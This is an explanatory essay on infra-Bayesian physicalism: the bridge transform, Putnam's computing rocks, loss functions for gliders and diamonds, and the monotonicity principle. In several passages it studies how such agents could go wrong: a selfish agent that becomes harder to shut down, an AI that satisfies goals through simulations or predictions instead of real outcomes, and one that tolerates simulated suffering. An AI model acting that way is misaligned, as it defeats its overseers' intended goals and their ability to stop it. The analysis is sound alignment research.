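Refinement is also why the transform never gives certainty that a program is unrealised. Kosoy explained to Filan that any description of the world might be a rough summary of a finer one. There could be structures smaller than quantum fields that run programs nobody suspects. A later section covers the strange consequences for an agent that wants some program not to run.

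The last of these results shows how information can be lost. Suppose a lamp is wired either to show green for 0 and red for 1, or the reverse. Under either wiring, the colour reveals the output. But if the two wirings are equally likely and the physical state describes only the colour, each colour has a probability of one half whatever the output is, and the program may be unrealised. If the state also includes the wiring, the colour and wiring together reveal the output. An agent that averaged its hypotheses before applying the transform could lose information in the same way. A physicalist agent avoids this by applying the transform to each hypothesis separately and then averaging the results.

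### Rocks that compute

Philosophers have argued for decades about when a physical system performs a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* starts from Hilary Putnam's account from the 1960s. On this account, a system performs a computation if we can match its physical states to the computation's states so that changes in the physical states mirror changes in the computation's states.

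Putnam's account makes computation very easy to find. As a rock warms in the sun, its temperature passes through *T*, *T* + 1, *T* + 2 and *T* + 3. If we label the first and third of these temperatures 0 and the other two 1, the rock has gone through the sequence 0101. On this account, it has performed the same computation as a circuit that keeps switching its output between 0 and 1.

In 1988 Putnam generalised the example into an argument against the view that the mind is a program. Any ordinary physical system goes through a series of different states, and one can label these, in order, with the states that any given finite automaton (a simple model of a computer) would go through. Every such system therefore implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. If an automaton has inputs and outputs, the system must match those too, but a system that does so still implements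 infinitely many automata with the same inputs and outputs. John Searle concluded in 1992 that whether something computes depends on how an observer chooses to interpret it.

If any rock could be said to run any program, a goal about which programs the universe runs would be useless. An agent that wanted the universe to simulate a large diamond could count any rock as that simulation and do nothing further.

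One reply is that a computer must also do the right thing in situations that don't arise. The rock would not have gone from *T* to *T* + 1 in the evening, when it was cooling down. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) says that a system that matches 3 × 3 = 9 on one occasion is multiplying only if it would have given the right product for other numbers too. David Chalmers and others reply that each state has to cause the next. The rock's states don't, because the sun causes its temperature to rise. Chalmers also requires different parts of the computation to correspond to different parts of the system. Jack Copeland objects that Putnam chooses the labels after the computation is already known, so whoever writes the labels does all the computing.

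These replies exclude the rock but may not be enough in general. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the causal requirement precisely. A system implements an algorithm if interfering with the system and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the interference and then running the algorithm. But they also discuss a result showing that if any translation is allowed, every neural network implements every algorithm, even by this causal standard. Some further limit on translations is necessary, and philosophers disagree about what it should be. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that computation is only an observer's description, while *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) argues for computational structure that doesn't depend on an observer.

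The bridge transform tests whether the rock's temperature would have been different if the program's output had been different, without anyone having to label physical states. Under any ordinary hypothesis about rocks and sunlight, the temperature would have been the same, so nothing shows that the rock runs the program. The transform is therefore a counterfactual account, but it varies the output while keeping the input fixed, whereas philosophers usually consider what a system would have done with another input. Because each input makes a separate program, a device that can only work out 3 × 3 runs that one computation and no other multiplication.

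The transform also deals well with a puzzle about labels that *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* raises. A circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high stands for 1, the circuit computes AND, but if high stands for 0, it computes OR. The puzzle is whether an observer has to decide which of the two it computes. Under the transform, the circuit realises both computations without an observer, because the two outputs are always opposites, and an agent that knows this will find that any physical state which settles one also settles the other.

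However, the transform relies on the joint belief Θ to determine what would have been different. An agent that believed the temperature of a rock depended on the output of a chess program would conclude that the rock was playing chess. Arbitrary hypotheses can therefore cause the same problem as Putnam's arbitrary labels. Kosoy told Filan that the agent's prior should include all sorts of possible links between programs and physics, and that evidence should narrow them down.

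Evidence alone can't determine which computations the physical world runs, since a hypothesis about a chess-playing rock may predict exactly the same temperatures as ordinary physics. But to match a thousand temperatures to a thousand moves, the rock hypothesis would need something like a list of a thousand arbitrary labels. A prior that favours simple hypotheses would give it almost no weight because of that length. This is a good answer to Putnam, because it explains what is wrong with his labels without ruling out unusual computers. However, it depends on a suitable prior, and Kosoy acknowledged in the same interview that she and Appel hadn't explicitly defined one. She thought it would not be hard to construct one by adapting Solomonoff's method.

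A weaker form of the triviality argument still holds, because the original transform never rules out that a rock is running any given program. This is harmless for an agent that wants diamonds, because the agent plans for the worst case, in which the rock is not simulating diamonds. It therefore still has to arrange for something that certainly will simulate them.

The *Encyclopedia* describes a milder complaint against accounts like Chalmers's, that they still count every physical system as computing something. A theory of what makes computers special might need to avoid this, but a goal only needs to distinguish between programs. It doesn't matter to a diamond maximiser whether a hurricane counts as a computer, as long as the hurricane isn't running the diamond program.

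### Whether realised computations are objective

Kosoy and Appel themselves raise a harder problem. If the agent's hypothesis includes some fact about programs, the transform always counts that fact as physically recorded. An agent that is certain that 7 × 9 is 63 will therefore conclude that the world has computed 7 × 9, even if its hypothesis describes a world of empty space. As with ordinary probabilities, changing the answer to 64 gives a result that the agent has already ruled out, so the claim that physics leaves the answer open can't pass the test.

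Θ is what one particular agent believes, although the theory was supposed to avoid giving any observer a special status. Suppose two agents have the same loss function, which is lower if a certain program runs, but only one of them already knows the program's output. They may look at the same world and disagree about whether the program runs in it, and so about how good the world is.

Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is itself part of the physical world. Once it has learned that 7 × 9 is 63, its memory is a physical record of that fact. A second agent that knows the first is a rational physicalist must agree that if the first learns the fact, the physical world contains a record of it. So realised computations may be objective in some sense, though Kosoy and Appel raise this only as a possibility.

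The reply works best when the agents know about each other and one of them worked out the fact in question. It doesn't matter when, because a physical state is a whole history. The reply works less well for a hypothesis about a world that the agent isn't in. The transform still counts everything the agent knows as recorded there, even though that world contains no memory of it. Such hypotheses have little influence on what the agent does, so the problem matters less, but the verdict about them still isn't objective.

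The theory needs a theorem that rational physicalist agents will agree, under stated conditions, about which computations the physical world runs. Kosoy and Appel suggest looking for one because an AI and its user need to agree about this as well as share a loss function. Agreement might also help defend against acausal attacks, because an AI could refuse to act on a hypothesis that its user would have no reason to believe.

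### No axioms yet

The choice of this transform over others is also open to question. Kosoy and Appel say that they did not originally arrive at the definition through the idea of freely altering outputs, and that most of its support comes from its mathematical properties. A test of which computations are running should ideally have those properties, but nobody has proved that only this transform has them.

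Such proofs exist for some other central concepts. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that entropy is the only measure of uncertainty, apart from the choice of unit, that meets a few simple requirements. A similar proof for the bridge transform would let people debate the requirements directly instead of judging the definition by its results in small examples.

The choice of transform can matter even in very simple cases. The conservative bridge transform, a revision described in a later section, keeps idempotence but only part of refinement. The original transform leaves open whether the calculator with the dead display is multiplying, while the conservative one implies that it is not. Two agents with the same beliefs and loss function could therefore act differently if their designers chose different transforms.

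## Writing goals about gliders and diamonds as loss functions

Once the agent has applied the transform, it has a belief about pairs (γ, α), where γ is the correct computational universe and α is the set of universes that the physical history leaves open. A goal is a loss function that assigns a number to every such pair. Writing one directly is impractical for most purposes because it must cover every combination of programs and outputs. Kosoy and Appel start from a loss function *L* that scores complete histories of a familiar kind, such as an agent's life or a game on a grid, then convert it into a loss function on these pairs.

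The conversion has the same form each time. The designer specifies which programs a history depends on, and a partial history *h* counts as real if the world runs those programs. If *R*(γ, α) is the set of real partial histories, the converted loss is

$$L_{\text{phys}}(\gamma,\alpha)=\min_{h\,\in\,R(\gamma,\alpha)}\ \ \max_{d\text{ extends }h}L(d)$$

where *d* stands for a complete history. The maximum fills in whatever the world hasn't computed in the way that gives the highest loss. The minimum then takes the real history with the lowest result. Taking the best history ensures that the loss never rises when the world runs more programs, a constraint that the next section examines.

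### An agent that cares about its own life

For a selfish agent, the program is the agent's own source code, *G*. It takes a history of the agent's actions and observations and returns the next action. A history is real if the world runs *G* on it and on every earlier part of it, and the actions in it are the ones *G* returned.

Suppose an agent can live for up to three days, and its loss is the number of bad days. If the world runs its code through two good days and then stops, the missing third day is assumed to be as bad as possible, so the loss is 1. If the world also runs the code through three good days somewhere else, the loss is 0, however badly the other copy fares. If only one copy exists and it lives all three days, the converted loss is the same as the original. Kosoy and Appel call the details of this definition somewhat arbitrary.

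"My own happiness" refers to a different program depending on which agent has the goal, while "Alice's happiness" always refers to the same one. Kosoy and Appel therefore let the loss function take the agent's source code as an additional input. If a designer copied a selfish user's loss function into an AI without fixing this input to the user's source code, the AI would care about itself instead of the user.

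### States the agent can't see

To specify a goal about something hidden, the designer must choose a set of states and write a second program. This transition program, *T*, takes the current state, the agent's action and a choice made by nature, and returns the next state. An observation rule specifies what the agent sees in each state.

In the earlier example of the diamond in the vault, the state records whether the diamond is there and whether a photograph of it covers the camera. Nature chooses whether a thief comes. If the agent has seen only pictures of the diamond, its observations fit both a history in which the diamond never left and one in which somebody put up the photograph and a thief took the diamond.

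A history of states is real if the agent experienced the visible part of it, the observations follow from the states, and at every step the world runs *T* and gets the result in the history. If the thief came, the world ran *T* on an input that included a thief, and the output was an empty vault. So the history in which the diamond stayed is not real, unless something else in the world ran *T* on an input without the thief. The loss depends on the states, so the agent gains nothing from the photograph.

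Kosoy and Appel also describe a version in which *T* doesn't take the agent's action as an input. The agent then affects the outcome only through its beliefs about how its own code's output relates to which runs of *T* take place.

### Gliders

Conway's Game of Life works similarly, but its state is spread over a grid. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The program *T<sub>t</sub>* takes a square patch of cells, 2*t* + 1 on each side, and returns the state of the middle cell *t* steps later. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

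A partial history is now a finite set of cells at particular times, with a value for each. It is real if it meets two conditions. First, for each cell it contains, it must also contain every earlier cell that could have affected it. Second, every program that leads from an earlier patch to a later cell in the history, whether over one step or several, must give the same answer in every universe in α, and that answer must match the later cell's value.

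Real chunks are therefore shaped like pyramids. To include a 5 × 5 patch with a glider and its border after four steps, a chunk needs larger patches at each earlier step, from 7 × 7 one step before to 13 × 13 at the start, for a total of 445 cell values. The worst completion fills the rest of the grid without adding any gliders, and the cells it fills in don't have to obey the rules of the game.

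A smaller automaton is simple enough to work through by hand. Its cells form a row, and each is 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if its value differs from its right-hand neighbour's, and 0 otherwise. The four one-step programs have outputs *T*(00) = 0, *T*(01) = 1, *T*(10) = 1 and *T*(11) = 0. Three cells *a*, *b* and *c* determine two cells one step later, *a*′ = *T*(*ab*) and *b*′ = *T*(*bc*). Let the loss be the number of 0s among *a*′ and *b*′, and suppose nobody has worked out the four outputs in advance.

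| What the physical world records | A best starting row *abc* | Real cells after one step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any | None | 2 |
| *T*(01) = 1 | 010 | *a*′ = 1 | 1 |
| *T*(01) = 1 and *T*(11) = 0 | 011 | *a*′ = 1, *b*′ = 0 | 1 |
| *T*(01) = 1 and *T*(10) = 1 | 010 | *a*′ = 1, *b*′ = 1 | 0 |
| Only that *T*(01) and *T*(10) are equal | Any | None | 2 |

In the second row of the table, the chunk consists of *a*, *b*, *c* and *a*′. The world hasn't computed *b*′, so the worst completion makes it 0. The extra computation in the third row neither helps nor hurts. In the last row, the world records a true fact about the programs but doesn't determine either program's output, so no later cell is real.

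The starting cells don't have to be computed, so the best starting pattern is always available. A goal that referred only to the starting pattern would therefore have the lowest possible loss in any world.

### One glider can stand for many

More strangely, the same definition lets one computation make two cells real. Suppose the goal concerns two cells that share no neighbours, *a*′ = *T*(*ab*) and *c*′ = *T*(*cd*). If the starting row is 0101, both are *T*(01), so the loss is 0 in a world that has computed *T*(01) once.

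Gliders behave in the same way. The program for a cell depends on the pattern around the cell and not on its position, so two gliders far apart on the grid are made of the same computations. If the world has run one glider for a thousand steps, a history with a million well-separated gliders lasting a thousand steps is also real. Kosoy and Appel describe their example agent as maximising the number of gliders, but under their definition it would have no reason to make a second one. It would do better to keep the first one going, because longer runs involve programs that the world hasn't yet computed.

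A designer could try to prevent this by writing a single program for the whole grid, so that a grid with two gliders would need its own run. This would help only as long as the agent didn't know that distant gliders have no effect on each other. Once it knew that, it could infer the output for two gliders from the output for one.

The agent's prior knowledge causes a related difficulty, because the transform counts it as physically recorded. An agent that already knew the small automaton's four outputs would assign a loss of 0 to every world. Similarly, an agent that understood gliders would consider them already real and would have nothing left to do. Nobody who asked for gliders would have meant this, although it may be consistent to say that the agent's mind ran the glider by working out where it would go.

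Complete ignorance doesn't give the agent a reason to act either. Suppose the loss is 0 if the world runs a certain program and it outputs 1, and the loss is 1 otherwise. An agent with no idea of the output plans for an output of 0, so it expects a loss of 1 whether it runs the program or not. Running programs lowers the expected loss when the agent is sure of a good result but not of the details. If it knows that exactly one of two programs outputs 1, but not which, it expects a loss of 1 from running neither and a loss of 0 from running both.

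### Diamond

Kosoy and Appel treat a theory of physics as something like a cellular automaton whose rules needn't determine everything that happens. Knightian uncertainty can cover the rest. The designer's program simulates how matter evolves according to the theory, and the loss function *L* scores the simulated histories. Roughly, a history is real when the world runs the simulation from the corresponding starting conditions. They say the method for automata should carry over, but don't work out the details.

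If it does carry over, so do its oddities. In classical physics, a perfect crystal with all its atoms at rest never changes, so an agent that knew this would count such a crystal as real from the beginning. The designer could instead specify warm diamond, whose atoms jostle in ways that are hard to predict. The agent would then be sure of getting diamond but wouldn't know exactly how the atoms would move, so it would have a reason to run the program. But it could follow one small patch of warm crystal and imagine the same patch repeated in every direction. The atoms in each patch would depend on the same computations, so a crystal of any size would count as real.

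Theories that involve chance pose a further problem, which Kosoy and Appel leave open. According to nuclear physics, a carbon-14 atom has a 50% chance of decaying within about 5,730 years. If the designer's program outputs that probability, it doesn't determine whether the atom is still carbon, so no history contains a definite amount of diamond.

The program could instead take a string of random bits as an additional input. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives an example of such a program, which computes a chatbot's reply to a question when all its random bits are 0. Each string then gives one definite history. But the loss takes the best real history and ignores how likely its bits were, so the probabilities in the theory would have no effect on the goal. If loose carbon atoms formed diamond by luck once in 2<sup>100</sup> runs, the agent could look for the lucky string and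 run the program only on that string.

This gap most affects the more careful definition of diamond. A designer who defines diamond by its molecular structure will probably use quantum mechanics, which predicts only the probabilities of measurement results.

### Scoring a policy

A policy π specifies what the agent does after each history it might experience. To score one, the agent starts from the results of the bridge transform, averaged according to the prior probabilities of its hypotheses. These form a single set *B* of contributions over pairs (γ, α). It then keeps the contributions that give weight only to *C*<sup>π</sup>, the set of pairs in which the agent behaves as π prescribes, and takes the worst case:

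$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi)=\max_{\substack{\theta\in B\\ \theta=0\text{ outside }C^{\pi}}}\ \sum_{\gamma,\alpha}\theta(\gamma,\alpha)\,L_{\text{phys}}(\gamma,\alpha)$$

The best policy is the one with the lowest score. Suppose the selfish agent with up to three days to live is offered a medicine. Under one hypothesis, which has probability 0.8, the agent has three good days if it takes the medicine and dies after two if it doesn't. Under the other, which has probability 0.2, the medicine spoils one day, and all three are good without it. Taking the medicine scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and refusing it scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

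Some hypotheses don't affect this choice. In a large enough universe, the agent's code might run on every possible input. In that case, a life of three good days would be real whatever the agent did. Kosoy and Appel count this as an advantage, because a hypothesis that predicts every possible experience is useless for planning. They acknowledge that one can construct loss functions for which such hypotheses matter, but consider those loss functions contrived.

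The difficult part is defining *C*<sup>π</sup>. The obvious definition, which requires the agent's code to follow π on every history, makes learning impossible. Suppose one of two levers, left or right, sets off an explosion, and a harmless test has shown the agent that the left one is safe. In the world where the left lever is dangerous, somebody could run the agent's code with a false memory of that test and connect its output to the lever. The policy "pull left if the test shows it's safe" would then cause an explosion in that world, and the score would include it. The agent could never act on its memories, because each of its choices would also apply to copies with fabricated memories.

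Under Kosoy and Appel's definition, the agent is responsible only for choices based on real memories. The agent must follow π on a history *h* only if the world also ran the agent's code on every earlier part of *h* and the code returned the actions that *h* contains. The copy at the lever doesn't meet this condition, because no test in that world ever showed the left lever to be safe. The copy's action is therefore outside the agent's control and counts equally against every policy.

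Kosoy told Filan that an agent that falls asleep still has continuous memories if its observations resume where they stopped. A memory of having done something the agent would never do breaks that continuity. The agent in this theory can also run programs on a computer, and a history in which the computer returned a wrong answer doesn't count either, since the agent couldn't learn anything from a computer it had to distrust.

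Little evidence supports this definition. Kosoy and Appel call it tentative, and their one result in its favour is that *C*<sup>π</sup> doesn't depend on what π prescribes for histories containing actions that π would never take.

They did check the scoring as a whole against the ordinary case. If the world consists of an agent and a separate environment, the physicalist score of a policy equals its usual worst-case expected loss. The proof assumes that nothing outside the agent runs the agent's code on histories that don't occur. In the counterfactual mugging described earlier, Omega might make its prediction by simulating the agent. A selfish physicalist agent would count the simulated situation as one it had experienced, so the two scores could differ.

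Kosoy and Appel also score source code by comparing the policy it produces with random policies. If one in 1,024 random policies does at least as well, the code's intelligence is log<sub>2</sub> 1,024, or 10 bits. No code can have an infinite score, so there is no physicalist counterpart of AIXI, although they expect that finite scores have no upper limit.

### Whether a simulated diamond is a diamond

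Under the computationalist stance, a simulated diamond is as good as a real one if the simulation is complete enough. Most simulations that people run wouldn't count because they leave out too much. A model of the world economy, for example, tracks a few totals but not the positions of atoms. But a simulation that ran the designer's whole program would count completely.

A simulated diamond might even count for more than a real one. A program that simulates carbon atoms according to classical physics gives an exact position for each atom at each moment. Real atoms follow other laws, so a real stone wouldn't give those same positions. Unless the designer allowed for some mismatch, only the simulation would count as a diamond.

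*Appearance and Reality* objects to treating simulations this way. It describes a simulated atom as symbols that a machine manipulates and users can interpret as the properties of a real atom. People who confuse those symbols with reality, it says, "get lost in a hermeneutic hall of mirrors", in which interpretations refer only to other interpretations. The bridge transform answers part of this objection, because it determines, without relying on anyone's interpretation, whether a program is running. The rest of the objection still holds. Even if the machine objectively computes how carbon atoms behave, it contains no carbon where the simulation places them, and almost everyone who has wanted a diamond has wanted real carbon.

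*Questioning Computationalism* attributes a broader worry to Sahil. One computation can run on many kinds of material, so a view that considers only the computation "cuts the ties" to the material, and Sahil thinks those ties matter. For example, Sahil predicts that language models will be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves very wilfully. In reply, one person offers themselves as a counterexample. They say that many copies of them are probably in simulations already, and that these copies still defend themselves by working out who might be simulating them and why.

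The reply assumes that a simulated copy of a person reasons as the person does, which somebody who thinks the material matters might deny. Settling this dispute about how simulated minds behave also wouldn't show whether the material affects how much something is worth. Kosoy and Appel start from the computationalist stance and don't try to refute somebody who values the carbon. Their theory can't express such a person's goal.

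### Counting identical copies

The rule that identical copies count only once also applies to the agent's beliefs about itself. Filan pointed out that some people consider themselves ten times as likely to be in a universe with ten copies of them as in a universe with one. Kosoy replied that for a physicalist agent it makes no difference whether a universe runs one copy or 80 copies with a given input.

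Copies that see different things are separate computations, and a loss function can depend on each of them. A designer who dislikes the best-history rule could instead add up the value of every distinct good life in the world, so that a million different happy people would be worth more than one.

But the total would jump if a single speck of dust looked different in one of two otherwise identical lives, because they would then count as two lives instead of one. An agent with this goal could create as much value as it liked by running the same life repeatedly with trivial changes. Counting physical copies avoids this jump but requires a rule for where one copy ends and another begins. Both approaches have awkward cases, but Kosoy's has the advantage of being precisely defined.

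The glider example shows that the rule also affects ordinary goals. Many people who want more of something, whether diamonds or whales, would be content with very similar items. But if two items were identical and far enough apart, this kind of loss function would give no credit for the second.

### Definitions that differ only elsewhere

Kosoy and Appel treat the choice between a classical and a quantum definition of diamond as simply a matter of definition. The two definitions might disagree only in other universes, so the choice seems harmless for an agent that knows which universe it is in.

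The difference between the classical and quantum definitions of diamond matters if simulations count. A computer in our universe can run the laws of another, so the agent could bring about any case in which the two definitions differ. A maximiser of classical diamond could fill a data centre with classical simulations, none of which would count as diamond to a designer who had meant the quantum definition. Similarly, an agent whose goal defined water as whatever fills rivers and quenches thirst could satisfy that goal by simulating Putnam's Twin Earth, but the simulation would not help an agent whose goal specified hydrogen and oxygen.

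The agent also has a reason to look for these cases. If one definition is easier to satisfy in a simulation than in a mine, an agent with that definition will build the simulation. Two definitions therefore have to agree about everything the agent could compute, not just about every stone ever dug up.

### From diamonds to people

Kosoy and Appel say that human preferences don't seem very different from a preference for diamond, with the "theory of people" in our brains replacing the theory of physics. Kosoy suggested to Filan that the programs might represent individuals, or that one program might represent a whole society, including its members' interactions. The agent would then want the universe to run one kind of society rather than another.

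Nobody has tried this, and it builds on the diamond case, which is only a sketch. Unlike the rules of an automaton, the theory of people in our brains is often probabilistic, so the method would first have to be extended to theories that involve chance. Our theory of people also uses rough summaries, such as that Alice is cheerful and will probably forgive her brother.

It matters a great deal how detailed a program the loss function refers to. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of a program that precisely describes all of a person's neurons and calculates how the person would respond to a kiss in a thunderstorm. It points out that somebody can work out, without running that program, that the person would dislike the kiss. This lets an agent think about suffering without causing it, as long as the loss function refers to the detailed program.

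If the loss function used the rough theory instead, it might refer to the same computation that predicts Alice would be happy. An AI could then satisfy the goal by making that prediction, even if Alice didn't exist. A program detailed enough to rule this out might no longer match the real Alice, because her neurons would diverge from any model within moments. The designer would need a description that fits the living Alice but not a quick prediction about her.

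## Goals that count some existence as worse than none

Whoever wrote a program for Alice would want an AI to prevent the world from running it on years of torture. They would probably rate a world where Alice lived only those years as worse than a world without her. In the first version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a designer can write a loss function that ranks the worlds this way, but the agent will act as if the torture made no difference.

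### Why more computation never hurts

The original bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't. Whenever it allows a claim that physics records certain facts, it also allows the claim that physics records those facts and any number of other true ones. A physicalist agent plans for the worst case its beliefs allow. If its goal counts some computation as bad, the worst case is that the computation is already running somewhere unobserved.

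Kosoy and Appel proved that the worst-case loss under the transform's results is the same for a loss function *L* as for

$$L_{\max}(\gamma,\alpha)=\max_{\gamma\,\in\,\alpha'\,\subseteq\,\alpha}L(\gamma,\alpha')$$

A smaller α′ means that physics records more facts, so *L*<sub>max</sub> is the highest loss that any amount of extra computation could bring about. It never rises as the world runs more programs. Allowing loss functions without this property would make no difference, so Kosoy and Appel require it from the start and call this requirement the monotonicity principle.

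Kosoy later explained it to a reader with a small example. A selfish agent without memory can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The world may run the agent's code on neither room, on one of them or on both. The principle then amounts to four inequalities:

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red}),\quad L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{green}),\quad L(\text{red})\ge L(\text{both}),\quad L(\text{green})\ge L(\text{both})$$

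Suppose the designer ignores them. An empty world has a loss of 5, seeing the red room adds 3, and seeing the green room takes away 4.

| Rooms the agent sees | Loss the designer wrote | Loss the agent plans for |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 8 |
| Red only | 8 | 8 |
| Green only | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

In the right-hand column, the green room still lowers the loss by 4, but the red room has no effect. The agent treats the red room as something that may already be happening, so it has no reason to prevent it.

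The inequalities don't compare the two rooms with each other, so an agent that must end up in one of them can prefer the green room. But it can't prefer an empty world to the red room. The reader asked whether the principle sets a baseline to which other values are added. Kosoy replied that it is only an inequality. A designer could add up values for different programs, as long as none were negative. Counting only the best history also satisfies the principle.

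For a selfish agent, death must be the worst possible outcome, and an additional copy of itself can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. For an agent that cares about the whole world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, and creating another world unconnected to ours can never be bad on balance, whatever happens in it.

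Most people can imagine lives so painful that it would be better not to live them, and worlds that it would be better not to create. Kosoy and Appel admit that such preferences seem coherent and that people apparently have them. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to it and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

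### Torture for the sake of an ice cream

A 2023 critique, *infra bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity*, argues that the problem comes from something more basic than physicalism. In its example, an agent can create a new person and torture them for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks. It therefore assumes that quarks already contain an enormous number of copies of this person suffering in exactly this way, and no copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because those would be good.

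The critique then assumes that each additional identical copy of an experience matters less than the one before. If the badness of *n* identical tortures is √*n*, the first adds 1, but one more on top of a trillion adds about 0.0000005. The ice cream keeps its full value, so the agent accepts the offer.

Many people find the assumption about copies plausible. Kosoy went further, telling Filan that the number of copies is "not even a well-defined thing". The agent could avoid the bargain by counting every copy in full, but infra-Bayesian physicalism would need rebuilding to allow that.

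An agent with ordinary probabilities doesn't have this problem. It might also suspect that a vast universe contains many copies of both the torture and the ice cream, but it has no reason to expect more copies of one than of the other. So their values shrink together, and the torture remains much worse than the ice cream.

Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes this assumption because it leads to good mathematical behaviour when the agent adopts a more detailed physics. She conjectured that this behaviour matters for learning but said nobody knew whether it was necessary. If the agent's hypotheses instead limited what could be hidden in a quark, it would refuse the bargain, even if it planned for the worst case and counted identical copies only once.

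Another commenter proposed changing what the agent treats as the worst case, so that uncertainty would pull outcomes towards what random disorder would produce instead of the worst thing imaginable. The agent could then rate a hell below an empty wasteland. Pessimism usually makes sense because random changes to a body or a city nearly always do harm. But random sabotage would probably improve a place carefully designed to cause suffering. Similarly, on a test with five choices per question, random guessing scores 20%, and scoring zero takes deliberate effort. The commenter did not know which of the theory's proofs would still hold after this change.

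### The responses of 2021

Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility. The first is that a perfect physicalist must obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to see themselves as part of physics, and people took centuries to stop treating the human mind as metaphysically special. From a person's own point of view, a description of the universe might also need a theory of which copy "I" will be. Somebody who expected to be the tortured copy would then object, even if a happier copy existed elsewhere.

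This may be true of people, but it doesn't help the designer of an AI meant to serve them, because the AI still couldn't represent what they want. A commenter suggested that evolution made people avoid intense suffering so strongly that, as a side effect, they sometimes prefer not to exist. That might explain the preference, but it gives an AI no reason to ignore the preference, since many things people value could be side effects of evolution.

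The theory itself may also be flawed. Kosoy and Appel already knew of a way to escape the principle, which was to keep only the transform's results in which as little as possible is running. They disliked it because it breaks refinement, the property that the transform's results become more precise as the agent learns more. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn in some way.

The third suggestion concerns beliefs about death. Nobody has experience of having died, so an open-minded agent should give some probability to an afterlife. Suppose that being dead has a loss of 10, a miserable life has a loss of 8 and a pleasant afterlife has a loss of 2. An agent that gives the afterlife a probability of one half expects a loss of 6 from dying, so it prefers death to a miserable life without violating the principle. Someone who appears to prefer non-existence to suffering might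 therefore doubt that death would end their existence.

The arithmetic works, but the interpretation makes the preference depend on a belief that many people reject. A person who is nearly certain that death is the end may still prefer it to a century of torture. The suggestion also doesn't help with worlds that nobody has created yet, because under every hypothesis about the afterlife, running an additional world of suffering and changing nothing else would never increase the loss.

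The last response is to accept the principle and its odd consequences. Kosoy later offered some considerations that would make this easier. One is that our universe seems able to run only a limited number of computations, so running a worthless one takes capacity that a good one could have used. This makes it bad in effect, even though the loss function gives it no negative value. She also suggested that people in hell might have no conscious experience, or that people might be confused in thinking hell worse than death. She placed this last idea at the weird end of her list.

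Limited capacity gives the agent a reason to replace suffering with happiness but no reason to replace it with nothing, which is the comparison people make when they say that a life was not worth living. That reason also depends on the agent having something good to do with the capacity. If the torture in the bargain used resources that nobody else needed, the agent would go ahead with it for the sake of the ice cream.

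### How an AI bound by the principle would behave

The consequences for an AI might be milder than these cases suggest. Kosoy and Appel imagined a user whose goal refers to a cellular automaton, a grid like the Game of Life. An AI somehow learns this goal and then acts on the converted version, which obeys the monotonicity principle. They argued that the result would be close to the best one for the user in all probable scenarios. An AI that creates what the user likes will usually leave little room for what the user hates.

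They named two exceptions. First, the AI would choose wrongly if its only options were the destruction of everything and a future even worse than that. They replied that something must already have gone terribly wrong for the AI to face such a choice. Second, the AI might create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, and be satisfied because one of them was good. They thought it would usually have no incentive to do this.

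They did find one situation with such an incentive. Suppose the AI is looking for a compromise between two users, Alice and Bob. It could make a separate world to suit each of them. If Alice's world contained things that Bob considered atrocities, the compromise would be much worse for Bob than the AI believed, because its version of Bob's goal would give the atrocities no weight.

Suffering as a by-product seems a more ordinary risk than either of Kosoy and Appel's exceptions. An AI might simulate people in detail to find out how they would react to a new drug or a new law. Under the monotonicity principle, nothing that happens to the simulated people can raise the loss, so even a slight improvement elsewhere would justify the simulations if the computing power had no better use. Kosoy and Appel say that their argument needs more careful analysis and that they may have overlooked ways for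 it to fail. They also expected fewer problems with an AI that imitates people instead of learning their loss function.

The 2023 critique argues strongly against relying on the prospect of lost opportunities to keep an AI from causing suffering. Kosoy replied that she wasn't calling for anyone to build a powerful AI on the first philosophical assumptions that occurred to her, and that researchers were not close to the confidence such a project would need.

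### Assuming that a program does not run

In April 2025, Ogren published a revised theory without the principle in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, working out mathematics that Kosoy had sketched earlier. It starts with a more general notion of a hypothesis. A computationalist hypothesis is a belief Θ about pairs (γ, α), which say what the programs output and which facts about them physics records. It must meet two conditions:

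$$\text{(1)}\quad \theta(\gamma,\alpha)>0\ \text{ only if }\ \gamma\in\alpha,\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad \theta^s\in\Theta\ \text{ for every }\theta\in\Theta\text{ and every }s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

Here θ<sup>*s*</sup> is what remains of θ after one applies the rule *s* and deletes the conflicting cases, as in the original transform's test.

The second condition prevents a hypothesis from fixing a program's output in a world that doesn't run the program. Suppose the answer to "7 × 9" could be 63 or 64. If Θ allows the answer to be 63 while physics leaves both answers open, it must also allow 64 while physics leaves both open. But Θ may allow only the case where the answer is 63 and physics records 63.

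Kosoy describes two rough consequences of the conditions. First, if the output of one program determines whether another runs, the first program must run too. For example, suppose a machine plays chess only when a test program outputs 1. Anyone who knew whether the machine played could tell whether the test program had output 1, so the world must have run the test. Second, if two programs are logically equivalent, the world runs both or neither.

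All results of the original transform meet these conditions if we ignore the physical states, but these results always include the possibility that the world runs every program under consideration. A computationalist hypothesis can exclude that possibility, and so imply that some program isn't running.

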